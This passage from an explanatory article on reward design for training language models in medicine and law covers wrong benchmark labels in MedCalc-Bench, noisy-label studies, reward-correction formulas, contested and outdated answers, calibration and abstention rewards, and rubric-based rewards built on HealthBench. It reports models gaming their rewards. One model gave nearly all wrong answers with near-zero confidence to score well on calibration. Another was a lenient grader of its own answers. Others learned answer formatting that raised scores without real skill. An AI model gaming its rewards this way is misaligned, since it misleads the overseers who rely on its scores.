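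They describe 27 per cent as a minimum because the 160 cases on which Gemini's copies didn't agree probably contain more errors. But the figure counts every disagreement as a mistake in the original, and the physicians sometimes sided with the original. If the originals were right in 20 per cent of all 286 disputes, about 229 would be wrong. That is 22 per cent of the test set, still far too many for an answer key, before counting any errors among the other 160.

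The similar results of the two Gemini reviews are only mildly reassuring. If Gemini gets a scoring rule wrong, all five copies may get it wrong in the same way, and a vote won't reveal the error. The physicians rejected 13 of the 50 recomputed answers. Only one physician worked on each case, so we can't tell how often a second physician would have agreed. Some cases had no single right answer because the scoring rule had changed or the notes covered several weeks.

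Wrong labels also make good models look worse than they are. In February 2026, the researchers tested four leading models, which scored between 62.5 and 69.4 per cent against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. Ye and colleagues also tried to reproduce the MedCalc-Bench scores that Anthropic had published a month earlier for its Claude models, and concluded that the company had probably used the original labels.

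### Training on original and corrected labels

To find out how the errors affect training, Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one on the original labels and the other on Gemini's recomputed ones. Everything else was the same, including the 4,593 cases, their order and the eight attempts per case. Most of the reward was for an answer within 5 per cent of the label, and a tenth was for a readable format.

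The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent. The last three rows use one of two sampling settings the researchers tried; with the other setting, the gaps were 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2 percentage points.

| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on recomputed labels | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 disputed cases, physicians' answers | 38.4 | 51.9 | 13.5 |
| 887 test cases, recomputed labels | 62.6 | 71.4 | 8.7 (from unrounded scores) |
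| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | 62.3 | 64.2 | 1.9 |
| MedCalc-Bench version 1.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 1.1 |
| MedQA | 78.2 | 79.2 | 1.0 |

Before training, both copies scored 28 per cent on the disputed cases. Training on the original labels therefore still helped, probably because most of those labels were right, but it helped much less.

The 13.5-point gap is the most trustworthy in one respect, because physicians supplied the answers. But Ye and colleagues chose those cases for their disagreement, so the choice of labels matters more for them than for typical cases. The gap is also only about seven cases out of 50. Its confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points looks narrow because the researchers averaged many checkpoints from the same two training runs, and it reflects little of how the gap might change with 50 different cases.

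The 8.7-point gap comes from a much larger test, but Gemini's recomputed labels also served as the answer key there. A model trained on Gemini's answers could learn to answer the way Gemini does, including its mistakes, and have those mistakes marked correct.

Part of that gap may also come from learning when to decline. The recomputed key gives "unknown" as the answer to 66 of the 887 cases, while the original key always gives a number or a date, so the model trained on original labels never earned an answer reward for "unknown". If it missed all 66 cases and the other model got them all right, those cases would account for 7.4 of the 8.7 points. The real contribution is probably smaller, and recognising an unanswerable question is valuable in itself. Comparing the models on the other 821 cases would show how much of the gap comes from better calculation.

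The results on the two revised versions of MedCalc-Bench are another reason for caution. One of the original developers posted these revisions, so their labels don't come from Gemini's recalculation. The task is of the same kind, but the gap is only one or two points. Ye and colleagues suggest that a small model has limited capacity to transfer what it learned. Much of the 8.7-point gap may instead come from the model learning patterns specific to the recomputed labels. The revised versions may also contain some of the old errors, which would favour the model trained on them.

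The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The model trained on recomputed labels did better on every test, and it stayed ahead on the 887 cases when the researchers repeated the training with nine combinations of settings. Even an 8.7-point difference could eliminate or double the gaps between the three best published results on MedCalc-Bench.

### Can reinforcement learning tolerate wrong answers?

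A wrong label does the most harm when the model is likely to make the same mistake. Suppose six of eight attempts at the coma question give the correct total of 10, and two count speech twice and give 13. If the answer key is also 13, GRPO gives the two wrong attempts an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct ones −0.58. If the key were mistyped as 103, no attempt would match it and the model would learn nothing from the question.

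*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes two of several 2025 reports that RLVR could cope with very unreliable answers. Shao and colleagues trained a maths model on answers that were all supposed to be wrong, and its accuracy came within 5 per cent of a model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues found that a model still improved greatly when up to 40 per cent of its rewards were flipped at random.

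Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' data and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the software did not recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

They then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, and a maths program and a judge model removed any supposedly wrong answer that matched one of them. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand and found no mistakes. The cleaning removed 16.4 per cent of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

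When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, its accuracy was 8 to 10 per cent lower than with correct answers. It did no better than a version rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box, right or wrong. This helps explain the earlier claims, since learning the answer format can raise a model's score without teaching it any mathematics.

The wrong answers had come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. It received 149 per cent more reward when trained on them than when trained on correct answers. MedCalc-Bench could have a similar problem if newer models tend to misread notes in the same way as GPT-4, because labels based on those misreadings would be especially easy to match.

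Random answers did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell well below the untrained model's. This is surprising because most of these numbers should match none of the attempts, leaving the model nothing to learn from. A few chance matches may have pushed the model strongly towards arbitrary answers, since GRPO gives a single match in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.87.

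Zhu and Kang's last experiment is the closest parallel to the medical one. They took 600 training questions from BIRD, a dataset in which models translate ordinary questions into database queries, and found and corrected errors in 372 of them. People had made these errors, mostly in ways that are hard to avoid when a question is ambiguous. Zhu and Kang trained five models on each version and tested them on a separate, corrected set of questions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower after training on the original version than on the corrected one. The models had between 32 and 685 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models like Qwen3-8B.

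These results are strong evidence that the quality of the answers matters. But "destructive" is too strong a word when most of the answers in the key are right. When a tenth of the maths answers were wrong, accuracy fell by only 1.5 per cent, and the model trained on MedCalc-Bench's original labels still got better at medical calculation.

### Correcting for random mistakes

A verifier can make mistakes even when the key is right. If those mistakes are random, a developer who knows how common they are can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai and colleagues use two rates for this. The rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers is ρ0, and the rate at which it rejects right answers is ρ1. They replace each observed reward with a corrected one:

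corrected reward = (observed reward − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

Suppose the verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers (ρ0 = 0.1) and rejects 20 per cent of right ones (ρ1 = 0.2). An observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14.

Apart from rounding, these rewards have the right averages:

- A right answer passes 80 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 + 0.2 × (−0.14) = 1.
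- A wrong answer passes 10 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 + 0.9 × (−0.14) = 0.

Any single reward may still be wrong, but over many attempts the model gets what a perfect verifier would have given it.

Without the correction, right answers would receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so random mistakes of this kind weaken the reward without reversing it.

The usual GRPO formula cancels out the correction because it scales rewards within each group, so rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

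In their experiments, they randomly flipped maths rewards at the rates in this example. Training with corrected rewards did almost as well as training with perfect rewards. Uncorrected training also lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 60.7 to 50.0 per cent, while the model trained with corrected rewards scored 60.8.

### Why the correction can't fix a wrong scoring rule

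The calculation assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject any right answer. A wrong label breaks this assumption, because the verifier then rejects the right answer to that question every time. On the coma question, the right answer, 10, always gets an observed reward of 0, and the wrong answer, 13, always gets 1. The formula changes these to −0.14 and 1.29, so the wrong answer still gets the higher reward, by a larger margin than before. More attempts don't help, because each one is graded against the same wrong label.

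If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a developer might set ρ1 to the average error rate, 0.2, although the true rate is close to 0 on most questions and 1 on the rest. To use the right rate for each question, the developer would have to know which labels were wrong, and could then fix them instead.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors which depend on an answer's content can leave some bias, and recommend improving the verifier as well. They tested one such pattern, in which the verifier rejected right answers more often when they were in an unusual format. The correction raised average accuracy over six maths tests from 17.6 to 31.2 per cent. A model can respond to that problem by writing its answers in the usual format, but when the key has the wrong coma score, the correct answer of 10 won't earn the reward in any format.

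Zhu and Kang tested a second version of the correction, which comes from the same paper and needs only ρ1. With half of the maths answers wrong, it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, even though they supplied the true error rates. On the database questions, models trained with it on the original answers were still 5.1 to 16.3 per cent less accurate than models trained on the corrected answers. The two teams' results are compatible, because Cai and colleagues were mainly correcting mistakes in checking, while Zhu and Kang were dealing with wrong answers in the key.

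### Errors in medical exam questions

Exam answers should be more reliable than GPT-4's extractions because people usually write and review the questions, but clinicians have still found wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Medical students screening questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found one about which nerve is associated with chewing, where the stored answer was the glossopharyngeal nerve. The correct answer is the trigeminal nerve.

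For *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, a practising physician read samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and another exam set. One MedQA question refers to a summary that isn't there. Others depend on missing images or units. Training on such questions rewards a model for guessing.

These errors are hard to count, partly because a doctor who disagrees with the key may be the one who is wrong. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes a careful way to account for this. American primary care physicians answered MedQA test questions, then saw the stored answer and answered again. The researchers counted a label error only if the physician still rejected the stored answer. This lets physicians catch their own mistakes, but it may also lead them to defer to a doubtful key.

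*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of model responses for research on detecting errors, shows how uncertain the result can be without that second look. Two clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions, and on 97 of them (30 per cent) neither chose the stored answer. This is not an estimate of MedQA's error rate, because the researchers picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong and the clinicians could see GPT-4's response. Some disagreements may also reflect differences between British and American practice.

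*From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 612 medical exam questions, most of which four leading models had disagreed about or all twelve models in the study had missed. The model was given the question, the options and the key, but not the other models' answers. A further review upheld 125 of its objections. Removing those questions raised every model's score by two to three points and hardly changed the ranking. Such errors may therefore matter little when comparing models, although clinicians still need to confirm the objections.

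Wrong labels could matter more in training, because developers often favour questions that a model finds hard. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight models chose the same answer. The auditor's objection to the key stood for 59 of those 94, or 63 per cent. A developer who selects the questions a model keeps missing may therefore select many of the wrong labels too. Selecting hard questions can still be worthwhile, as Fleming-R1's results suggest.

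GRPO offers some protection against a wrong answer key when the model never gives the stored answer, but this protection is weak on multiple-choice questions. Even if the model picks the wrong stored letter in one attempt out of ten, a group of eight attempts has a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one match. When there is a match, training makes the attempts with the right answer less likely.

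Answer keys that software generates from hospital records can be much worse than exam keys. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test based on real patient records, an emergency physician reviewed 241 records and judged 44 per cent of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5 per cent plainly wrong. The physician found no correct answers in the category about changes, because the software had confused orders made during the hospital stay with the medicines patients took home. A model trained on these answers would learn to make the same mistake.

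Ye and colleagues used models to find suspicious answers and physicians to settle them, an approach that would also suit exam questions. Before training a model on the questions it keeps missing, a developer could pick out those where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. A physician could check a few dozen of them in a day, and a pattern in the key's mistakes might help find many more.

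## What happens when experts disagree or the accepted answer has changed?

If experts disagree about a question, rewarding a model for matching one stored answer teaches it to give that answer and treats the others as mistakes. If the accepted answer has changed, training keeps reinforcing the old one until somebody updates the answer key. Rewarding the model for stating its confidence or declining to answer can help, but the evidence for this comes mainly from general questions, not medical or legal ones.

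### Outdated, contested and incomplete questions

An answer key that was correct when written can be wrong a few years later. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for people in their fifties with at least a 10 per cent risk of heart disease or stroke over ten years and no raised risk of bleeding. In 2022, it left the decision for people aged 40 to 59 to doctors and patients, and advised people of 60 and over not to start. An old exam question about a 55-year-old with a 12 per cent risk may still have "start aspirin" in its answer key. A model trained on that question today would get no reward for saying that the choice depends on the patient.

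Precedents change too. Under a rule from the 1984 *Chevron* case, American federal courts generally accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. But it let earlier decisions based on the rule stand, so replacing every old answer would create mistakes.

On other questions, qualified people disagree today. For example, physicians disagreed when they graded DeepSeek-V4-Pro's use of medical evidence. The lowest kappa among them was 0.48, which would mean agreement on about 74 per cent of decisions if yes and no verdicts were equally common.

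A question can also lack the facts needed to answer it. For example, a doctor could not calculate the albumin-corrected anion gap of the man in MedCalc-Bench without knowing his albumin level.

A verifier handles all of these questions in the same way, whereas a good doctor would follow the current aspirin advice, explain both sides of a disputed treatment and order the missing albumin test.

### How a match-or-miss reward treats a 55/45 split

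Suppose 55 per cent of experts would choose treatment A and 45 per cent would choose B, and the key stores the choice of one expert picked at random. If a model answers A with probability x, its average reward is:

0.55x + 0.45(1 − x) = 0.45 + 0.10x

This is highest when x is 1, so the model does best by always answering A, just as it would if 99 per cent of experts preferred A. A user therefore cannot tell from its answers which questions are contested.

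The answer key usually stores one fixed answer. If that answer is A, and the model chooses A in five of eight attempts and B in the other three, GRPO gives each A attempt an advantage of +0.77 and each B attempt −1.29. Training therefore discourages arguments that nearly half of the experts would accept.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Developers could ask for a probability instead. Suppose the model states the probability q that an expert would choose A, and its reward is 1 minus the squared error. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the expert chose A and 1 − q² if the expert chose B. With the 55/45 split, the average works out as:

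average reward = 0.7525 − (q − 0.55)²

| Stated probability of A | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.7500 |
| 0.55 | 0.7525 |
| 0.70 | 0.7300 |
| 0.90 | 0.6300 |
| 1.00 | 0.5500 |

The best response is 0.55, which matches the split exactly. But stating 0.50 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025, so a model would need a lot of data to learn the difference between a slight majority and an even split.

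The calculation also assumes that the answers in the key vary as the experts' answers do. If the key always lists A for this question, the model scores best by giving A a probability of 1. A model could still learn about disagreement from many similar questions answered by different experts, as long as it can't memorise the answers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for scoring each confidence against a right-or-wrong label. Its method compares confidence across a set of questions, aiming to answer as many as possible at the level of risk a user accepts. This still seems to require someone to decide which answers are right.

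The reward must also include credit for a correct answer. Suppose the model gives an answer and its confidence in it, and loses reward only for the squared error of that confidence. If A is marked correct 55% of the time and B 45%, answering A with a confidence of 0.55 or B with a confidence of 0.45 gives the same average squared error, 0.2475. A nonsense answer with zero confidence gives no error, so it gets the highest reward.

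*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows this happening. The table compares four of its results. Overconfidence is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy.

| Reward during training | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.2% | 52.7 points |
| Correctness only | 43.9% | 45.7 points |
| Squared error only | 0.6% | 0.9 points |
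| Correctness minus squared error | 66.5% | 6.9 points |

The model trained on squared error alone had almost perfect confidence scores because nearly all its answers were wrong and it gave them almost no confidence. Subtracting the squared error from a reward for correctness removes the incentive to give wrong answers. If the model states the best possible confidence for each answer, A earns 0.55² = 0.30 on average, B earns 0.45² = 0.20 and nonsense earns 0. It isn't clear why this combined reward also produced much higher accuracy than rewarding correctness alone.

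Training brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on average, but its confidence remained a poor guide to which answers to trust. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the model was more confident in the right one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent before training and 67 per cent after training on correctness alone.

*CalibraRL* (2026) uses a similar combination for questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. A wrong answer receives a reward of at most −1, and less when the model is confident, so the model can't get a positive reward for a wrong answer by lowering its confidence.

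### Rewarding abstention

Developers can also set rewards so that a model does better on average by declining to answer when it is unsure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) sets a confidence threshold, τ, for each question. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and "IDK" (I don't know) scores 0. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering scores p − τ on average, so the model should answer only when p is above τ. On the 55/45 question, it should answer A when τ is 0.5 and decline when τ is 0.6.

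Other methods use a fixed penalty, λ, for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and declining earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a method called TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent. TruthRL's reward would therefore favour answering A on the contested question. Another method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains separate models with different penalties. A penalty of 3 would raise the threshold to 75 per cent.

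These rewards encourage a model to decline, but they don't ensure that it estimates its chance of being right accurately, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* acknowledges. Its experiments use short factual questions, which are much easier than questions about a disputed treatment. The closest medical example is from Ye and colleagues, who trained a model on recomputed MedCalc-Bench answers, which allowed it to earn a reward for "unknown".

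Declining to answer is reasonable when the albumin level is missing, although asking for it would be better. But declining doesn't help someone choosing between two reasonable treatments, who needs to hear about both, and it doesn't fix outdated answers. A model can be very confident about the old aspirin advice because training rewarded that answer every time, so neither a confidence score nor a threshold would flag it.

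### One court's decision as the answer

A judgment records what one court decided, and another court might have decided differently. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tried to measure how much the outcome depends on the judge, using 18,937 French appeal rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law lists factors that judges may consider, such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but doesn't specify how to weigh them.

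Zambrano trained a separate model on the rulings of each of 13 presiding judges and compared these models with a general one trained on a much larger set of other judges' rulings. A language model extracted facts from each judgment, such as what each parent had asked for. The prediction models used these facts to choose between residence with the mother, residence with the father and shared residence. The table compares the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on each judge's held-out rulings. The averages were calculated from the published scores.

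| Algorithm | Judges whose own model did better | Average advantage of own model |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5.3 points |
| XGBoost | 9 of 13 | 2.9 points |
| Support vector classification | 9 of 13 | 5.8 points |

The paper's abstract reports a larger gap, with a best score of 92.85 for a single judge's model and 82.63 for the general model. But those scores come from different algorithms and different sets of rulings, so the gap exaggerates the effect.

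The results are moderate evidence that the judge matters. No two judges ruled on the same case, and many sat in different cities, so a judge's model may reflect local families or court habits rather than the judge. The facts also came from the judgments themselves, and judges may describe parents in ways that fit the decision. Some results are evidence against it. The random forest model for a judge in Bordeaux scored 89.2 on the rulings of a judge in Chambéry, while the Chambéry judge's own model scored 80.6.

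Giving several judges the same file would be a much better test, but Zambrano says judges tend to take offence when someone suggests they are inconsistent.

If two judges would make different decisions about the same child, a model's reward depends partly on which judge heard the case. Over many cases, training favours the more common decision. In the French rulings, 67 per cent of children went to live with their mother, so a model that always answered "mother" would match the court's decision for about two-thirds of the children without using the facts of any case.

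Telling the model who the judge was might improve its predictions, but since 2019 French law has forbidden reusing judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions. Zambrano replaced the names with pseudonyms. Even where using judges' names is legal, it would teach the model what a particular judge tends to do, which may differ from what the law requires.

### Errors in the judgments themselves

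Courts also make outright errors, such as imposing a sentence above the legal maximum. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find and correct errors in Chinese criminal judgments. They changed the charge, prison term or fine in some of a set of 8,700 judgments. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max correctly identified whether a judgment contained an error 92.0 per cent of the time, but its accuracy at correcting errors was 74.1 per cent. GPT-5.1 scored 86.4 per cent at detecting errors and 50.9 per cent at correcting them.

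The test can't show how often real courts get the law wrong, because Li and colleagues inserted the errors and assumed that the original judgments were correct. People also had trouble restoring the originals, scoring 70.1 out of 100 for their corrections on a sample of 150 judgments, compared with 53.8 for Qwen3-Max. Some human corrections may have been lawful but different from the court's decision.

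A developer could use such a model to clean court records before training. Suppose 2 per cent of judgments contain an error, and the model classifies 92 per cent of both sound and faulty judgments correctly. Out of 10,000 judgments, it would flag 184 of the 200 faulty ones and 784 sound ones. Most of the flags would be false alarms, which would be a serious problem for an appeal court. The developer, however, could discard every flagged judgment and lose less than a tenth of the data. Doing so could also remove lawful but unusual sentences, leaving training data that covers an even narrower range of court decisions.

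### What the key could record instead

The most useful fix for outdated answers is to store a date and a source with each one, and a jurisdiction for legal questions. With these records, a developer could have found every answer that relied on the 2016 aspirin advice when it changed in 2022. Without dates, a mixture of old and new answers looks like a disagreement among experts, and a squared-error reward would teach the model to be unsure about advice that the task force had already replaced.

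Updating the answer key doesn't undo earlier training. Suppose a model has learned the old answer so well that it gives the new one in only 1 per cent of attempts. Only about 8 per cent of groups of eight attempts will then contain the new answer, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce in the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the new advice would probably work faster. A model that looks up the current guideline before answering might not need retraining.

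For a contested treatment, the answer key could accept both A and B. Training would then stop pushing the model away from B. But if every attempt chooses A or B, every attempt earns a reward of 1, and the model learns nothing further. It therefore wouldn't learn to mention the alternative. On a question with four options, accepting two also raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25 to 50 per cent.

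Recording how the experts split gives the model more to learn from. If 11 out of 20 physicians choose A, the developer can score the model's stated probability of A against 0.55. But with only 20 physicians, the share among all physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 77 per cent. Narrowing that range to about five points either side would take around 400 physicians for a single question, which is expensive, so the method only makes sense for a small number of important questions.

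The share of experts who choose A is not the probability that A is better. Some may choose it out of habit, and just after a guideline changes, most doctors may still follow the old one.

### Training only where physicians agree

The simplest option is to avoid contested questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no checks for grading health advice. They used GRPO to train three small Qwen models on part of HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They kept only the criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as sending someone to emergency care when necessary, because they expected these to give a more reliable reward. The reward itself, however, came from RubricsTree's checks.

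Relative test scores rose by 66.7 per cent for the smallest model, 55.3 per cent for the middle one and 40.3 per cent for the largest. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the rest of HealthBench, so we can't tell from these gains whether choosing uncontested criteria helped.

This approach leaves out cases where good doctors disagree about which of two treatments to choose. The team also excluded conversations between clinicians, where such disagreements probably come up most often. A model could improve on everything that remains and still present a disputed treatment as the obvious choice. Even when physicians agree on an answer, a later trial may overturn it.

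Physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree on how to talk about it. In HealthBench, one of the behaviours physicians agreed on was responding appropriately under uncertainty. Doctors who would choose different treatments might all want the patient to hear about both options and what would favour each. A grading criterion can reward a response for doing this, which isn't possible when the response is only checked against a stored multiple-choice letter.

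## What can serve as a reward when there is no answer key?

Developers can replace the answer key with an expert-written text or with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for grading a response. Rubric rewards have raised models' scores for health advice, even when a language model wrote the criteria. But much of the evidence comes from HealthBench, a single set of physicians' criteria that researchers often use for both training and testing. The evidence from law is more limited, and language models used to judge legal drafts still pick the worse of two fairly often.

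Many professional tasks have more than one good answer. Two competent lawyers could write different pleadings (the documents that set out each side's case to a court) from the same case file. They might lead with different arguments, but both should get the dates right and ask for something the court can grant. A rubric lists requirements like these, so either draft can earn a reward.

### How HealthBench scores a response

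OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, most of them synthetic, and 48,562 different criteria, according to *Medmarks*. A conversation has about 11 criteria on average. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule. Each criterion carries up to 10 points, or up to 10 penalty points if it describes something a response shouldn't do. A judge model decides whether the response meets each one, and the score is:

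score = (points earned − penalties) / positive points available

Suppose a woman writes that she is 22 weeks pregnant, that it burns when she urinates and that she has some ciprofloxacin left over from last year. The table shows an invented rubric and two responses.

| Criterion | Points | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises her to get a urine test soon | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her not to take the ciprofloxacin | +7 | No | Yes |
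| Lists warning signs, such as fever | +5 | Yes | No |
| Says she can take the ciprofloxacin for now | −9 | Yes | No |

The positive points add up to 20. The first response scores (8 + 5 − 9) / 20 = 0.20, and the second scores 15 / 20 = 0.75. The first response stays above zero because its good advice outweighs the penalty for its bad advice on the drug. A response that only told her to take the ciprofloxacin would score −0.45. HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations and raises the average to zero if it is negative.

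RLVR is the simplest case of this scheme, in which the only criterion is whether the answer matches the key. Developers can also use both kinds of reward. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project in which checking answers where possible and using rubrics elsewhere worked better than either alone.

### Turning rubrics into rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics that other models had written. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, GPT-4o used the question and its reference answer to write a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

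One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial. Doctors disagree about when bicarbonate helps such patients, so a rubric, like an answer key, can reward one side of a dispute.

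During training, the model wrote 16 responses to each question and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, graded them. The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria. In the first, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is a weighted share:

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and avoiding a pitfall 0.9. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important and one optional, for a total weight of 3. A response that misses one essential criterion and meets the rest earns 2 / 3 = 0.67, even though the instructions for writing the rubrics describe such a response as invalid.

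In the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 10, and the software converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. This lets the judge fail a response for one fatal error, but nobody can see how it weighed the criteria. In both methods, GRPO uses the rewards to compare the 16 responses.

The second method worked better. The researchers compared it with training in which the judge gave a single overall score without a rubric. The rubric-trained models scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench and, after similar training on science questions, up to 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science. These are relative gains, according to the version of the paper presented at ICLR in 2026. For an earlier version, Scale AI, where the researchers worked, reported a relative gain of 28 per cent on HealthBench, a rise of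 seven points from 24.9 to 31.9.

The gain also depends on the judge. When Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with four judges, rubrics added between 0.1 and 4.7 points. Rubrics did only slightly better than having a judge give a single score after reading the reference answer.

### Who should write the criteria?

To compare sources of criteria, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

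| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on experts' answers | 20.4 |
| Single score, no reference answer | 23.9 |
| Single score, with reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model's criteria, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8 |
| Model's criteria, with reference answer | 35.9 |

When a model was given an expert's answer, it wrote grading criteria about as useful for training as those written by physicians. This is impressive because the test used physicians' criteria, which should have favoured the model trained on them. Without the expert's answer, the criteria it wrote worked no better than a single overall score given with that answer as a reference. The expert's knowledge therefore seems to matter about as much as the checklist format.

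But some of the reference answers in this project came from stronger language models, not experts. One model can then write criteria based on another model's answer, and a third can use them to assign the reward, without a doctor having looked at the case.

The weights mattered surprisingly little. In a related experiment, the score was 37.2 with full rubrics and 38.8 without the category labels. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and the researchers suspect this is because language models are bad at anticipating which mistakes a response will contain.

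### Reusing general criteria

HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months to build, and most of its criteria fit only the conversation they were written for. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) looked for criteria that developers could reuse. They started with HealthBench's conversations about health data, such as requests to write up a clinic visit. Software grouped the criteria by meaning, and experts revised the groups. This produced 29 general criteria, one of which is that a response shouldn't invent clinical information.

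For each new question, a language model rates how relevant each criterion is and keeps about 11 or 12 of them. A response gets +1 for each positive criterion it meets, −1 for each negative one and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average. All the criteria count equally, so poor formatting can lower the reward as much as harmful advice does. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

For one prompt, the model had to turn a few facts about a child's ear infection into a standard clinic note. Before training, Qwen3-32B added possible examination findings that the user hadn't mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, and its response scored −0.25. After training, it wrote a shorter note with only the facts it was given, which scored 0.82.

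On the health data tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 34.5 per cent with Health-SCORE, compared with 32.1 per cent when GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria for each question. Yang and colleagues report that the method is also competitive with training on the physicians' original criteria. But Gunjal and colleagues found that four generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than criteria written for each question.

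The difference may lie in choosing the relevant criteria, since Qwen3-8B scored only 5.1 per cent when Yang and colleagues used all 29. One criterion, for example, is that the answer should provide a combination therapy. This is right for some illnesses but wrong for a simple bladder infection, which needs one antibiotic. The physicians who wrote the original criteria had a particular patient in mind, but here a model has to decide whether each criterion applies. Its choices agreed with the physicians' criteria 83 per cent of the time.

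Some of the benefit may also come from telling the model what graders look for. Yang and colleagues put the selected criteria in the prompt as well as in the reward. When they added the criteria to GPT-5's prompt, without training it, its score for taking account of context rose from 22.5 to 49.7 per cent.

### A model that grades itself

Grading is also slow. A judge that checks four responses per conversation against 11 criteria makes about 44 decisions. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that grading took 70 to 80 per cent of the time in each training step. They therefore had Qwen3-32B grade its own responses against HealthBench's criteria, which cut the time per step by up to 30 per cent.

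Qwen3-32B was trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on the other 1,000, a difficult subset called HealthBench Hard. GPT-4.1 graded the test answers. The model scored 14.7 per cent before training, 44.6 per cent after training with a fixed copy of the original model as the grader, and 50.0 per cent after training in which it graded its own answers. GPT-5 scored 46.2 per cent.

Physicians still set the standard, and the model only decides whether a response meets it, so this is less circular than it sounds. On decisions that physicians had also made, the models agreed with them reasonably well. Qwen3-32B scored 0.67 for agreement (on a scale up to 1) and GPT-4.1 scored 0.71.

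However, Qwen3-32B is a lenient grader. It gave its own responses from before training 28.8 per cent on HealthBench Hard, almost twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them. GRPO only compares responses to the same question, so being equally lenient towards all of them wouldn't harm training, but repeatedly missing the same kind of mistake would.

Ye, Yue and colleagues also raise each negative score to zero during training, whereas HealthBench does this only to the final average. In the pregnancy example, a response that only recommends the ciprofloxacin would earn 0 instead of −0.45. A useless but harmless response would also earn 0, so training would not favor it over the harmful one.

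Self-graded training improved completeness most clearly, along with attention to context. But the responses became longer and harder to read.

### Training and testing on the same criteria

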